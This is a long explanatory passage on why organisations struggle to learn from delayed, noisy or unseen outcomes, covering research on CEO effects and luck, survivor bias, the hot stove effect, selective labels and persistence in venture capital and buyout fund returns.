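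In the study by Denrell and colleagues, the first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. After 100 searches, organisations that passed credit back one step at a time needed about 22 moves, while those that learned only from the payoff needed about 192. Giving credit to the last 30 moves at once helped at first, but organisations that did this ended up slower than those that passed credit back step by step, because most of the 30 moves had been random wandering and they turned them into a routine.

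Replacing people also did harm, because knowing the right move is of little use if a newcomer then takes over and doesn't know the next one.

Passing credit back one step at a time is slow when the path is long. Suppose the reward comes at the end of 100 actions. Even if the system repeats the same actions on every attempt, the first action gets no credit until the 100th attempt. With a learning rate of 0.2, as in the maze, its value takes about 500 attempts to reach half the correct level. If each step were a month, one attempt would last more than eight years. A program can save time by replaying stored attempts, but this adds no new evidence about whether another path would have been better.

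### What helps, and where it fails

The most direct remedy is to find out how long the delay is. The simulated managers who knew it found the best split, and a factory manager who knew that improvement takes a year would not have cancelled the effort in month three. But measuring a delay takes a lot of data. Rahmandad and colleagues note that it took decades for a consensus to emerge on the delays in capital investment. Even when a manager knows the delay, the feedback can be out of date. If today's output reflects a decision from three months ago, it shows how that decision should have been different, but the manager is doing something else by now.

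People may also know about a delay and still not change what they do. Players in the beer game knew that deliveries took weeks. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a newer simulation study, reviews experiments in which people kept struggling despite practice, complete information about the task or pay that depended on their results.

A causal model, meaning an understanding of what leads to what, could let a manager work out the later effects of a decision without waiting for them, but only if the model is accurate. In Rahmandad's simulations, firms that started with correct values settled on a strategy after 343 periods, compared with 1,830 for firms that started with random values. Firms that started with a mixture of the two took 1,712 periods, almost as long as those with only random values. When he changed the payoffs halfway through a run, firms with their old beliefs did worse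 than before, and a new burst of experimenting didn't solve the problem.

In *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, simulated decision makers who knew the right move at only a few points sometimes did worse than those who knew nothing, because they put too much value on reaching those points, even when they were a detour. A founder who has read that successful companies hire a head of sales early might similarly plan the whole first year around that hire. The study suggests gaining some experience of the problem before using outside advice.

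Intermediate measures let a manager see progress before the final result arrives. The factory's manager could count breakdowns every week and see them falling while output was still low. In effect, this is a value estimate, because a fall in breakdowns is valuable for the extra pumps it leads to later. But the manager can rely on it only if someone has seen that link hold before and it also holds in this factory. In the newspaper's trial of automatic renewal, the number of days readers spent subscribed was a similar early measure, and it was misleading for months.

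## How luck hides skill in company results

A manager who knows how long a result takes to arrive can still misread it, because part of the result is luck. Suppose a new chief executive adds 2 percentage points a year to a company's return on assets, which is its profit divided by the value of what it owns. With average luck, the return would go from 8% to 10%. But in a typical year, customer bankruptcies, exchange rate changes and competitors' mistakes push the return about 10 points up or down. A first-year return of 17% or 1% would therefore be ordinary, and neither would reveal much about the chief executive.

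### How many years it takes to see skill

Averaging over several years helps, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If σ is the typical size of one year's luck, the average of n years is typically off by σ/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. A common rule is to take an effect seriously once it is twice the standard error. For an effect of size δ, that happens when δ = 2σ/√n, so the number of years needed is:

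n = (2σ/δ)²

With an effect of 2 points and noise of 10 points, the company would need 100 years of results to detect the effect. If the executive added only 1 point, it would need 400 years. Even these figures are too low for reliable detection, because an effect exactly at the threshold will look too small half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2 points, the company would need about 200 years of results. The chief executive of a large US company typically serves six years, which is long enough to detect only effects of about 8 points or more.

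The formula also assumes that luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. But a lucky patent or a long contract can raise profits for a decade, and those ten good years are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Comparing a company with similar ones reduces the noise, because some of the luck affects them all. Suppose that shared luck, such as a change in the oil price, accounts for 8 points of noise and the company's own luck for 6. (The squares add up, so the total is still 10.) Subtracting the competitors' average return removes the shared part, but adds a little of the competitors' own luck:

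| Comparison | Remaining noise, in points | Years needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| One similar company | 8.5 | 72 |
| Ten similar companies | 6.3 | 40 |
| A very large number | 6 | 36 |

So comparison helps a lot, but even a perfect set of competitors leaves the company needing 36 years.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If one action is 2 points better than another on average and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse action will score higher in about 44% of single comparisons, and updates based on those comparisons would push the policy in the wrong direction. It takes about 200 tries of each action for the difference to reach two standard errors. Developers reduce the noise much as an analyst would, by subtracting the expected score for that situation and training on the difference. They can also run an AI agent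 through the same simulated company hundreds of times.

### The dispute over how much chief executives matter

Each chief executive has too few years of results to be judged individually, but researchers can pool data from thousands of companies to estimate how much chief executives differ as a group. The usual method is variance decomposition, which divides the variation in yearly returns among its possible sources. Analysts first estimate how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, then how much with the industry and the company. They attribute the remaining differences between one tenure and the next to chief executives.

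Quigley and Graffin (2017) report in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* that most estimates of the chief executives' share are near 15%. In their own data, the share rose from 18.0% to 52.8% when they changed the order of the steps to put chief executives first.

In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that chance could account for most of the variation in company returns attributed to chief executives. According to Carrier Management (2015), he analyzed data on the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012, and chief executives appeared to explain 17.7% of the variation. He then replaced every return with a random number and repeated the analysis. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, but they still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

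Random numbers produce this result because their average over a few years rarely matches their average over the next few, and the method attributes the difference to the chief executive. A rough calculation predicts the size of the error. Quigley and Graffin had 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. After fitting an average for each company, the analysis fits another 2,228 averages for the chief executives (3,627 minus 1,399). If the data were pure noise, each of these would explain about 1/20,348 of the variation, or 10.9% in total. Quigley and Graffin got 11.0% when they ran Fitza's test on their data.

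They objected that statisticians have a standard correction for this. With the correction, the share was 13.0% for real returns and zero for random ones. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely chief executives differ while allowing for how unreliable an average of a few years is. With this model, the share was 21.8% for real returns and 0.1% for random ones.

That deals with year-to-year noise but, as Quigley and Graffin conceded, not with luck that lasts as long as a chief executive's tenure. A new chief executive may launch a successful product the previous one developed or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherit a recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin expected such luck to cancel out over many chief executives, because it can hide skill as easily as it can look like skill.

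This argument doesn't work, because variance decomposition measures how widely results are spread, and luck unrelated to skill also widens the spread. If skill typically varies by 2 points between chief executives, and luck that lasts a whole tenure varies by 3, their results will vary by about 3.6 points. The variance credited to chief executives would be more than three times the variance due to skill.

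In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) used more realistic assumptions about chance and still found the effect of chief executives almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method he used. Other researchers have since confirmed a high estimate in a much larger sample, according to FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, a record of replications. But a larger sample doesn't separate a chief executive's skill from luck that lasts for their whole tenure.

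Delay also makes the estimates harder to interpret. When Quigley and Graffin matched chief executives with returns one year later, the share attributed to the executives rose slightly, but it fell substantially with a lag of two or three years. It is still an open question how much of a new chief executive's early results are due to the previous one.

The multilevel estimates imply more realistic numbers for the formula, with yearly noise of about 5.7 points and a typical difference between chief executives of about 3.7 points. A chief executive 3.7 points better than average would need a little over nine years of results to show it, and one 2 points better would need 32. Both periods are probably too short, because Quigley and Graffin left out the most extreme 2% of returns and part of the 3.7 points may be luck.

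### What happens when the boss is in hospital

Absences caused by chance are a better test of whether chief executives matter. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared years with and without a hospital stay for the same chief executive at the same firm, so lasting differences between firms could not explain the result. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers.

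A hospital stay isn't quite random. Trouble at the firm might make its chief executive ill, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors don't link to stress. A chief executive might also put off treatment until a quiet period, so they looked separately at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The results held up both times, and also among firms that kept the same chief executive afterwards.

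People who spend ten days in hospital miss more than ten days of work, because they are also absent before or after the stay. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for an average of 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who had no stay. The half-point drop in profitability therefore reflects a fairly long absence.

This is good evidence that having a chief executive at work makes a difference, but much weaker evidence that some chief executives are better than others. If all of them were equally skilled, firms would still do worse when theirs was away, but the chief executives' true share in a variance decomposition would be zero. The half-point effect was clear across thousands of firms, but a single firm with yearly noise of 5.7 points would need about 500 years of results to detect it.

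Share price reactions to the deaths of chief executives provide some evidence on differences in skill. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found that these reactions predicted later changes in operating performance, which suggests that shareholders had some idea of which chief executives were helping their companies. Jenter and colleagues also concluded that many chief executives reduce the value of their companies. If shareholders can tell which ones do, they may be using information beyond yearly profits, such as what they know about those executives' decisions.

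### How long a company must excel

With enough companies, some will have long winning streaks by luck, so streaks are harder to attribute to skill than they look. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes how Rebecca Henderson of MIT begins her strategy course by having about 70 students stand up and toss coins. Those who get tails sit down, and after six or seven rounds one student is left standing. Henderson then jokingly asks the winner whether the secret is the T-shirt or the flick of the wrist.

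Company results are harder to judge than coin tosses because one good year makes another more likely, even without unusual skill. If each year's ranking were random and independent of the last, a company's chance of spending ten years in a row in the top 10% would be one in ten billion. If instead a company in the top 10% had a 60% chance of staying there the next year, about one company in 1,000 would manage ten years in a row, even if every company had the same odds.

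Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a model of this kind, in which a company's rank next year depends only on its rank this year and on chance, with the same odds for every company. There were more long-term winners in the real data than in the model, so luck alone doesn't explain them all. But the model also produced enough lucky winners to fool many observers. In an early version of the research, reported in *Lucky or Good?* (2010), 45 of the 865 firms with at least 11 years of data had reached the top 10% five or more times, and chance alone would have produced about 37.

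Two of the researchers, Raynor and Ahmed (2013), turned the test into a practical standard in *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*. To bring the odds that luck explained its results below 10%, a company with ten years of data had to be in the top 10% in all ten, and one with 45 years of data had to be there in 16. They also accepted companies that stayed in a somewhat lower band for long enough. Out of more than 25,000 companies, 344 qualified. Of the companies held up as models in 19 well-known studies of business success, barely 12% met the standard.

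In *Good, Great, or Lucky?*, an independent analysis of 53,038 firms in 93 countries, Polson and Scott (2012) also found that few had demonstrably outperformed similar firms. Many good companies may not have existed long enough to prove that they are good, and most chief executives don't serve for ten years.

Passing the test doesn't explain why a company did well, and Raynor and Ahmed found the reasons hard to identify. They compared the behaviour of exceptional and average companies in nine industries, but acquisitions, innovation, risk-taking and attention to customers didn't distinguish the two groups. They then looked at how the companies seemed to think, and settled on two main rules: compete on something other than price, and put revenue before cost.

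Rules found after several other explanations have failed need testing on new companies, and nine industries is a very small sample. One of the nine top performers, the grocery chain Weis, broke both rules and still spent 28 consecutive years in the top 10%. It never reached the top 10% from 1996 until the data ended in 2010.

### Why the biggest winners may not be the most skilled

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the most successful companies may not be more skilled on average than the next most successful. In their model, some people or firms are in situations where early success breeds more success, so a little luck can grow into an enormous result.

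In a hypothetical set of 400 companies, 200 are well managed and 200 are not. Half of each group sells in a steady market, where 80% of the well-managed companies and 20% of the others make $10 million. The rest sell in a market where customers tend to buy whatever is already popular, and each company either makes $100 million or fails. Management matters little in that market, with 12% of the well-managed companies and 8% of the others making $100 million.

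| Result | Well-managed companies | Other companies | Share well managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| $10 million | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Less than $10 million | 108 | 172 | 39% |

The companies that made $100 million are better managed than the failures, but an investor looking for good managers would do better to pick from those that made $10 million, because the largest profits mostly reflect which market a company was in. An investor who knew each company's market could avoid this mistake by comparing companies within the same market.

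Pop music seems to follow this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US charts from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

How much luck hides skill depends on the kind of luck. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. When each firm drew its luck once and kept it, and a few draws were extremely large, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to about half, where it had started, because the luckiest firms were never replaced. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even though extreme luck was still possible. Long survival is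 therefore good evidence of skill when luck soon passes, but much weaker evidence when one early stroke of luck can protect a company for decades.

### How boards pay and dismiss for luck

Boards of directors could remove some of the luck from company results by comparing their company with its competitors, but the evidence suggests that they often don't. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked at profits that chief executives clearly hadn't caused, such as those from changes in oil prices and exchange rates. Chief executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of this profit as for any other dollar of profit.

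They found less pay for luck at companies with stronger oversight, which suggests that some chief executives had too much influence over their own pay. Boards may also have a better reason to pay for luck, since competitors can afford to hire a chief executive away in a boom and the board may have to pay more to prevent it.

Some executives lose their jobs because of bad luck. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015). When an industry's performance fell from among the best 10% to among the worst 10%, boards were twice as likely to force out their chief executives. Those boards were partly punishing chief executives for a downturn they hadn't caused.

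One possible defence is that hard times may reveal who is skilled. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows how this could work with an example in which skilled people succeed at first 60% of the time and unskilled people 40%. After a success, resources and reputation help everyone, so the chances rise to 70% for skilled people and 59.5% for unskilled people. After a failure, skilled people still succeed half the time, but unskilled people succeed only 5% of the time. If the two groups start out equally large, someone who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being skilled, while someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance.

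These numbers are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on them. If unskilled people recovered from failure 30% of the time instead of 5%, the 87% would fall to 53%, and two successes would again be the better sign. But the general point could justify a board in dismissing a chief executive whose company does much worse than its competitors in a slump, though not one whose company falls no further than they do.

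## Decisions whose outcomes are never seen

A board that dismisses its chief executive in a slump never finds out how the company would have done if that person had stayed. It sees only the successor's results, from different years. Outcomes can be missing or unclear for four reasons: a company rejects an option, it stops a project before the result is in, it fails and drops out of the data that other people study, or the result arrives but informed people disagree about what it shows.

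The results people see are a biased sample because results don't go missing at random. People drop options that look bad, cancel projects that seem to be going badly and study companies that did well.

### One bad year

Suppose a company can find customers at trade fairs, which reliably bring in $100,000 a year, or through a new online channel, which brings in $220,000 in a good year and $20,000 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the online channel averages $120,000 and is the better choice. The manager doesn't know this. She tries the channel and keeps it as long as its average so far is at least $100,000.

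Half of the managers who follow this rule have a bad first year and go back to trade fairs, believing that the channel is worth $20,000. Others start well and give up after later bad years. About 680 out of 1,000 such managers drop the better option within ten years, and they then get no further results that could change their minds.

Overestimates don't last. A manager who makes $220,000 in the first year overestimates the channel by $100,000, but she keeps using it, and her average falls towards $120,000 in later years.

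Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then won't jump on a cold one either (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Denrell and March showed that the effect works against both risky and new options. A company can therefore look timid because its managers repeat what worked, even if nobody in it dislikes risk.

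Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that managers can come to undervalue an option if they use it less after poor early results, even if they don't drop it completely. In his example, an option's results have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

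If the first two results average +1, ten more typically bring the average down to about 0.17. But if the first two average −1, one more typically brings it up only to −0.67. The error is proportional to the standard deviation of the results, so a standard deviation of $100,000 would make the estimate about $14,000 too low on average.

Careful statistics only partly solves this. Denrell also looked at Bayesian learners, who start with a reasonable expectation and allow for how few results they have seen. Most of these learners are still too pessimistic, but their beliefs are right on average because a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

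Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect. If the managers had to keep the online channel for five years before judging it, only 19% would then drop it, compared with almost 63% who would have dropped it by that time under the original rule. But waiting five years with a channel that averaged $80,000 would cost $100,000.

Denrell says experiments on individuals support the hot stove effect, and finance researchers have used it to explain how much risk executives take. But *On the decision to explore new alternatives* (2013) describes people trying too many new things as well as too few, and partly explains both by their reliance on a few past experiences. A few experiences usually won't include a rare disaster, so a strategy that makes a little money in most years and ruins the company one year in thirty can look attractive for a long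 time.

Rejecting an opportunity can also make the next decision harder. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a firm whose information becomes more precise each time it accepts an opportunity and returns to a baseline each time it rejects one. A company that stops entering new countries may therefore become worse at judging which country to enter.

### Projects cancelled before the result

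Suppose a company cancels a new product after eight months of weak sales. The product then earns nothing, and the company's records list it as a failure. Sales might have recovered in month 14, but the company can't find out because it canceled the product.

The problem is much more serious in medicine, where doctors may withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest from patients they don't expect to recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates out the patients whose outcome is uncertain and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to them. This is better than counting every death as proof that the prediction was right. But the experts have also seen few such patients recover, partly because doctors stopped treating them. Managers who review a cancelled product are in a similar position.

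### Companies that left the record

Managers can fill some of the gaps in their own experience by watching other people. For example, a manager who dropped the online channel after one bad year might see a competitor doing well with it. In *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, Park and Puranam found in simulations that watching others can help even when they know no more than the learner.

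The trouble is that failed competitors are much harder to watch. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed how this makes risky practices look good even when they have nothing to do with average performance. Here is a hypothetical set of 200 companies:

| Approach | Companies that failed | Companies that survived | Average over all 100 |
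|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10, losing $4 million each | 90, making $6 million each | $5 million |
| Risky | 60, losing $5 million each | 40, making $20 million each | $5 million |

The two approaches are equally good on average. But someone who studies only the survivors will find that risky companies make more than three times as much as the others, and a book about the 40 most profitable companies would feature only risky ones. If each failed risky company had lost $10 million instead of $5 million, the risky approach would have averaged $2 million and been the worse choice, but the survivors' results would have been the same.

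Denrell concluded that observers of existing companies tend to overrate uninformed decisions and putting all of a company's resources into one thing, because both lead to a wide range of results. In an article for Stanford, Krakovsky (2004) describes a seminar where Denrell heard that people who had started several companies were unusually persistent and good at persuading sceptics. It struck him that a founder would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

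Studying failures as well as successes is an improvement, but Denrell accepted that it wouldn't reveal what causes success, because luck and other factors would still affect the results. People also describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result, calling a bold decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't.

A manager's own experience can make risky options look worse than they are (the hot stove effect), while other people's successes can make them look better than they are (survivor bias). There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

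### When people disagree about what happened

People may learn little even from a result they can see. In *The Uncertainty of the Past* (1975), James March and Johan Olsen examined how organisations learn when it isn't clear what happened or why. In the simple picture of learning, people act on their beliefs, their actions have effects, and they revise their beliefs in response. March and Olsen pointed out that each of these steps can fail. An employee may learn something but have no power to change what the organisation does. People may credit an action for a result it didn't cause, which is known as superstitious learning. And when events are unclear, people tend to see what they would like to see, or what trusted colleagues say happened.

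Different targets add to the disagreement. Levitt and March (1988) stressed that organisations interpret outcomes by comparing them with targets. If a product makes $8 million in sales, a department that hoped for $6 million will remember a success, while one that hoped for $10 million will remember a failure.

### Near misses and imagined histories

Some organisations have few important events to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they try to learn more. One is to examine a rare event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience, by treating near misses as if they had been accidents or by imagining how history could have gone differently. A company that has lost one major customer in ten years could study the 20 who nearly left, or imagine what would have happened if a competitor had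 launched first.

These methods may add confidence without adding knowledge. March and colleagues distinguished agreement about the past from a correct interpretation of it, and said their methods guaranteed neither. If ten managers spend a week reviewing a failed launch, they may well agree on the cause. But they are all drawing on a single launch, whose outcome may have depended partly on luck, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

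Near misses contain new facts. If 12 of the 20 customers who nearly left complained about the same fault, the company has learned something it couldn't have learned from the one who left. But a near miss is ambiguous, because people can take it as a sign either that danger is close or that the safeguards work. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses where the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning. According to Georgetown McDonough School of Business, they thought apparent success made organisations complacent.

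Organizations don't always learn from frequent failures either. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* notes that studies of historical records tend to find that failure improves later performance, while close observation of hospitals showed that they didn't learn from the problems their nurses met every day.

Imagined histories are weaker evidence than near misses because they contain no new observations and depend on what the people imagining them already believe. They can still help people find contradictions in a plan or think of something to test. A manager who imagines that customers would have accepted a price rise with a better explanation can try two different letters at the next renewal and learn from how customers respond. Without a test like that, the exercise probably increases people's confidence more than their knowledge.

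### Why more of the same data doesn't help

A label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. Labels are selective when outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to act on. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), is bail. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether they would have returned for trial.

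Suppose a company receives 100 product proposals, approves 40 and sees 20 of those succeed. Any number of the 60 it rejected might also have succeeded, so the success rate for all 100 proposals is somewhere between 20% and 80%. If the company received 10,000 proposals and the approval and success rates stayed the same, it would know the success rate of approved proposals very precisely, but the range for all proposals would still be 20% to 80%.

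The committee may have rejected proposals for reasons that aren't on paper, such as a bad meeting with the team. An analyst therefore can't safely narrow the range by assuming that rejected proposals would have done as well as approved ones that look similar on paper. When decision makers know more than the record contains, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) establishes only ranges unless it adds further assumptions.

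Retraining a system on its own decisions can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example that works like a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's model can raise its score for one group only by lowering its score for the other. At first it slightly favours the smaller group, which makes up 10% of applicants, and the lender approves only them. They all repay, so retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as it can. With data on everyone, the model would have stopped favouring them and the lender would have approved both groups.

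A shop can make a similar error when it forecasts demand. Suppose weekly demand for a product is 50, 100 or 150 units, equally often, and the shop stocks 110. If its forecasting system ignores the weeks when the product sold out, it will estimate average demand at 75 instead of 100. If the shop then stocks 80, the system will count only the weeks with demand of 50. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that this kind of learning underestimates demand. The paper's method treats a sold-out week as evidence that demand exceeded the stock, and raises the next order.

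### Trying some of what looks bad

The most direct solution is deliberate exploration, or sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to see its result. If the company carries out ten of its 60 rejected proposals, picked at random, and two succeed, the likely range for the success rate of all proposals shrinks from 20–80% to about 22–53%. That is still wide, but ten more proposals chosen in the usual way wouldn't have narrowed it at all.

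*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses the same solution for an AI system in which one component decides which actions another may carry out. The system has to try some rejected actions, at a known rate that doesn't depend on their scores. If it tries one in 20, each result can stand for 20 rejected cases. Choosing at random among the actions that passed doesn't help, because the rejected ones still have no chance of being tried.

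Random assignment can produce some of this evidence without anyone approving a proposal they dislike. Suppose a company randomly assigns proposals to two committees. Of every 100 proposals it receives, the strict committee approves 30, of which 18 succeed, and the lenient one approves 50, of which 24 succeed. If the lenient committee approves everything the strict one would, six of its 20 extra approvals succeeded, or 30%. Lakkaraju and colleagues also used differences between decision makers to evaluate predictions. The outcomes of proposals that both committees would reject remain unknown.

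For those cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests relying on experts where they consistently agree. This takes little effort, but it is a mistake if the experts agree because they all had the same bad experience years ago. Valdrighi and colleagues more cautiously assume the worst within a plausible range for each rejected case. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome, though it requires some knowledge of that range.

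Sometimes a company or investor can follow what happens to a candidate or startup it rejected. The candidate may take a job with a competitor, and the startup may raise money from another investor. The result isn't quite what the company or first investor would have got, since the candidate has a different boss and the startup a different investor, but it is much more informative than no result.

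How much it costs to learn about options that would normally be rejected depends on the size of the decision. A lender can approve a few loans at random and accept some losses to find out whether applicants it would have turned down repay. Buying a competitor or appointing a chief executive is too large a decision to make at random. A company can run small trials of options it would normally reject, such as selling in one city before deciding about a whole country, but a short trial may end before the slower effects appear.

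## Whether venture capital and buyout funds repeat their results

Investment funds are one of the few parts of business where the same people repeatedly make the same kind of large decision. The partners of an investment firm raise one fund after another, and each fund eventually pays out a definite amount of money. Investors in the funds keep records of the bad ones as well as the good ones. If some managers have lasting skill, these records should show performance persistence, which means that managers who did well before tend to do well again.

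Venture capital funds invest in start-ups, and buyout funds use a lot of borrowed money to buy whole companies, usually mature ones. A firm called the general partner chooses each fund's investments, while pension funds, university endowments and wealthy people supply most of the money. The general partner starts raising its next fund once it has invested much of the current one, so investors have to judge the firm long before they know how the current fund turned out.

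A fund's return also depends on when it invested, because a booming stock market raises the price of almost everything a fund sells. Researchers therefore often use the public market equivalent, or PME, which compares what a fund paid its investors with what they would have earned by putting the same money in the stock market over the same period. A PME above 1 means the fund beat the market.

Kaplan and Schoar (2005) give two examples in *Private Equity Performance*. A fund that invests $50 million in March 1997 and returns $100 million three years later has earned 26% a year, but its PME is 0.97, because the same money in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would have grown to $103.5 million. A fund that invests $50 million in March 2000 and returns $50 million in March 2003 has earned nothing, but its PME is 1.69, because the same money in the index would have shrunk to $29.5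 million.

Funds differ widely on this measure. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, ranked US funds against others started in the same year and divided them into quarters. Venture funds in the top quarter had an average PME of 2.60, compared with 0.41 in the bottom quarter. For buyout funds, the averages were 1.81 and 0.68. An investor who could pick the top funds in advance would earn much higher returns, but some of those funds did well only by luck.

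### How well one fund predicts the next

Kaplan and Schoar tested for persistence with a regression, a statistical method that fits a line through past results. In simplified form, it was:

PME of this fund = a + b × PME of the same firm's previous fund + everything else

If b is zero, the previous fund's PME doesn't help predict the next fund's. If b is 0.5, a firm whose last fund had a PME 1 point higher than another firm's can expect its next fund's PME to be half a point higher than the other firm's. Kaplan and Schoar had 398 funds with a known predecessor, most of them started before 1995. They estimated b at 0.54 for all funds together, 0.69 for venture capital and 0.17 for buyouts.

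They also divided funds into thirds. After a fund in the top third, a firm's next fund was in the top third 55% of the time and in the bottom third 11% of the time. After a fund in the bottom third, the next was in the bottom third 44% of the time and in the top third 19% of the time. Researchers have struggled to find similar persistence among mutual funds, which buy shares that anyone can buy.

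Two funds from one firm sometimes own stakes in the same company, which could make their results look alike. Kaplan and Schoar therefore predicted a fund's result from that of the firm's fund before last, typically raised six years earlier, and b was still 0.39. Their data had a more serious weakness, because funds reported their results voluntarily and later researchers found errors in the database. But Kaplan and Schoar found even stronger persistence in a small set of results published by public investors.

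### Separating lasting differences from luck

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, objected that this regression can't distinguish skill from luck. It predicts the next fund's result from the last fund's result alone, so a result of 2.0 leads to the same prediction whether it came from skill or luck.

The equation also can't describe a firm that is permanently better, because it predicts that every firm's performance will drift back to the same average, however skilled its partners are. Suppose b is 0.69 and a firm's latest fund is 1 point above average. The equation predicts that its next fund will be 0.69 points above average, the one after that 0.48, and the fifth 0.16.

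Two funds from the same venture or buyout firm overlap for almost six years on average, and the luck they share in that time also shows up as persistence in the regression. Korteweg and Sørensen estimated that this overlap explained about 44% of the apparent link between the results of funds from the same firm.

They explain their alternative with 60 imaginary firms that make two investments each. Half of the 120 investments succeed. If every firm had a 50% chance each time, about 15 firms would succeed twice, 30 once and 15 never. Suppose instead that 20 succeed twice, 20 once and 20 never. That is too many double winners and double losers for chance alone, so the firms must differ in their chances of success. This pattern would arise if those chances were spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

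But as with chief executives, it is easier to show that firms vary than to identify the good ones. A firm with two successes would have only a 70% chance of being in the best third, and its next investment would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 83% for firms that really are in the best third.

The full model divides a fund's return into three parts: a lasting advantage or disadvantage of the firm, luck shared by funds the firm runs at the same time, and luck that affects one fund only. To separate the first two, it uses the covariance of two funds from the same firm, which measures how far their results move together:

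covariance = 100 × σ²(firm) + N × σ²(shared)

Here σ(firm) is the typical size of the lasting yearly difference between firms, σ(shared) is the typical size of one year's shared luck, and N is the number of years the two funds overlap. The 100 is the square of the ten years over which a fund earns the firm's advantage. Shared luck makes a firm's funds resemble each other only when they overlap, so if funds with no overlap still resemble each other, the firm has a lasting advantage or disadvantage.

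Korteweg and Sørensen applied this to 1,924 finished funds raised between 1969 and 2001. Because of lasting differences between firms, those in the top quartile could expect to earn investors 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than those in the bottom quartile. But in the basic version of the model, these differences accounted for only about 3.5% of the variance in venture capital results. Shared luck accounted for about 10%, and luck affecting a single fund accounted for the rest.

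Luck affects returns so much that a track record is slow to become informative. A venture firm whose first five funds put it in the top quartile has a 37% chance of truly being a top-quartile firm, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. For a buyout firm, the chance is 47%. Korteweg and Sørensen concluded that an investor would need to see at least 25 past funds to identify a top venture firm with reasonable certainty. A firm that raised a fund every three years would start its 25th in year 72 and, if that fund lasted the median 14 years, finish it in year 86. About 95% of the venture firms in the data had managed five funds or fewer.

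### What investors know when they have to decide

Even these calculations assume that the past funds have finished. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when those funds are still running, in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, the published version of their 2020 paper. They used records from institutions that had invested in 1,408 venture funds and 929 buyout funds, all American and started between 1984 and 2015. Because the records come from investors, a general partner can't hide a bad fund by no longer reporting on it.

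They first compared each fund with its predecessor's final result, or with its value at the end of 2020 if it was still running:

| Previous fund's final quartile | Next venture fund in top quartile | Next venture fund's average PME | Next buyout fund in top quartile | Next buyout fund's average PME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 45% | 2.22 | 35% | 1.29 |
| Second | 25% | 1.25 | 23% | 1.18 |
| Third | 17% | 1.05 | 20% | 1.11 |
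| Bottom | 10% | 0.75 | 14% | 0.97 |

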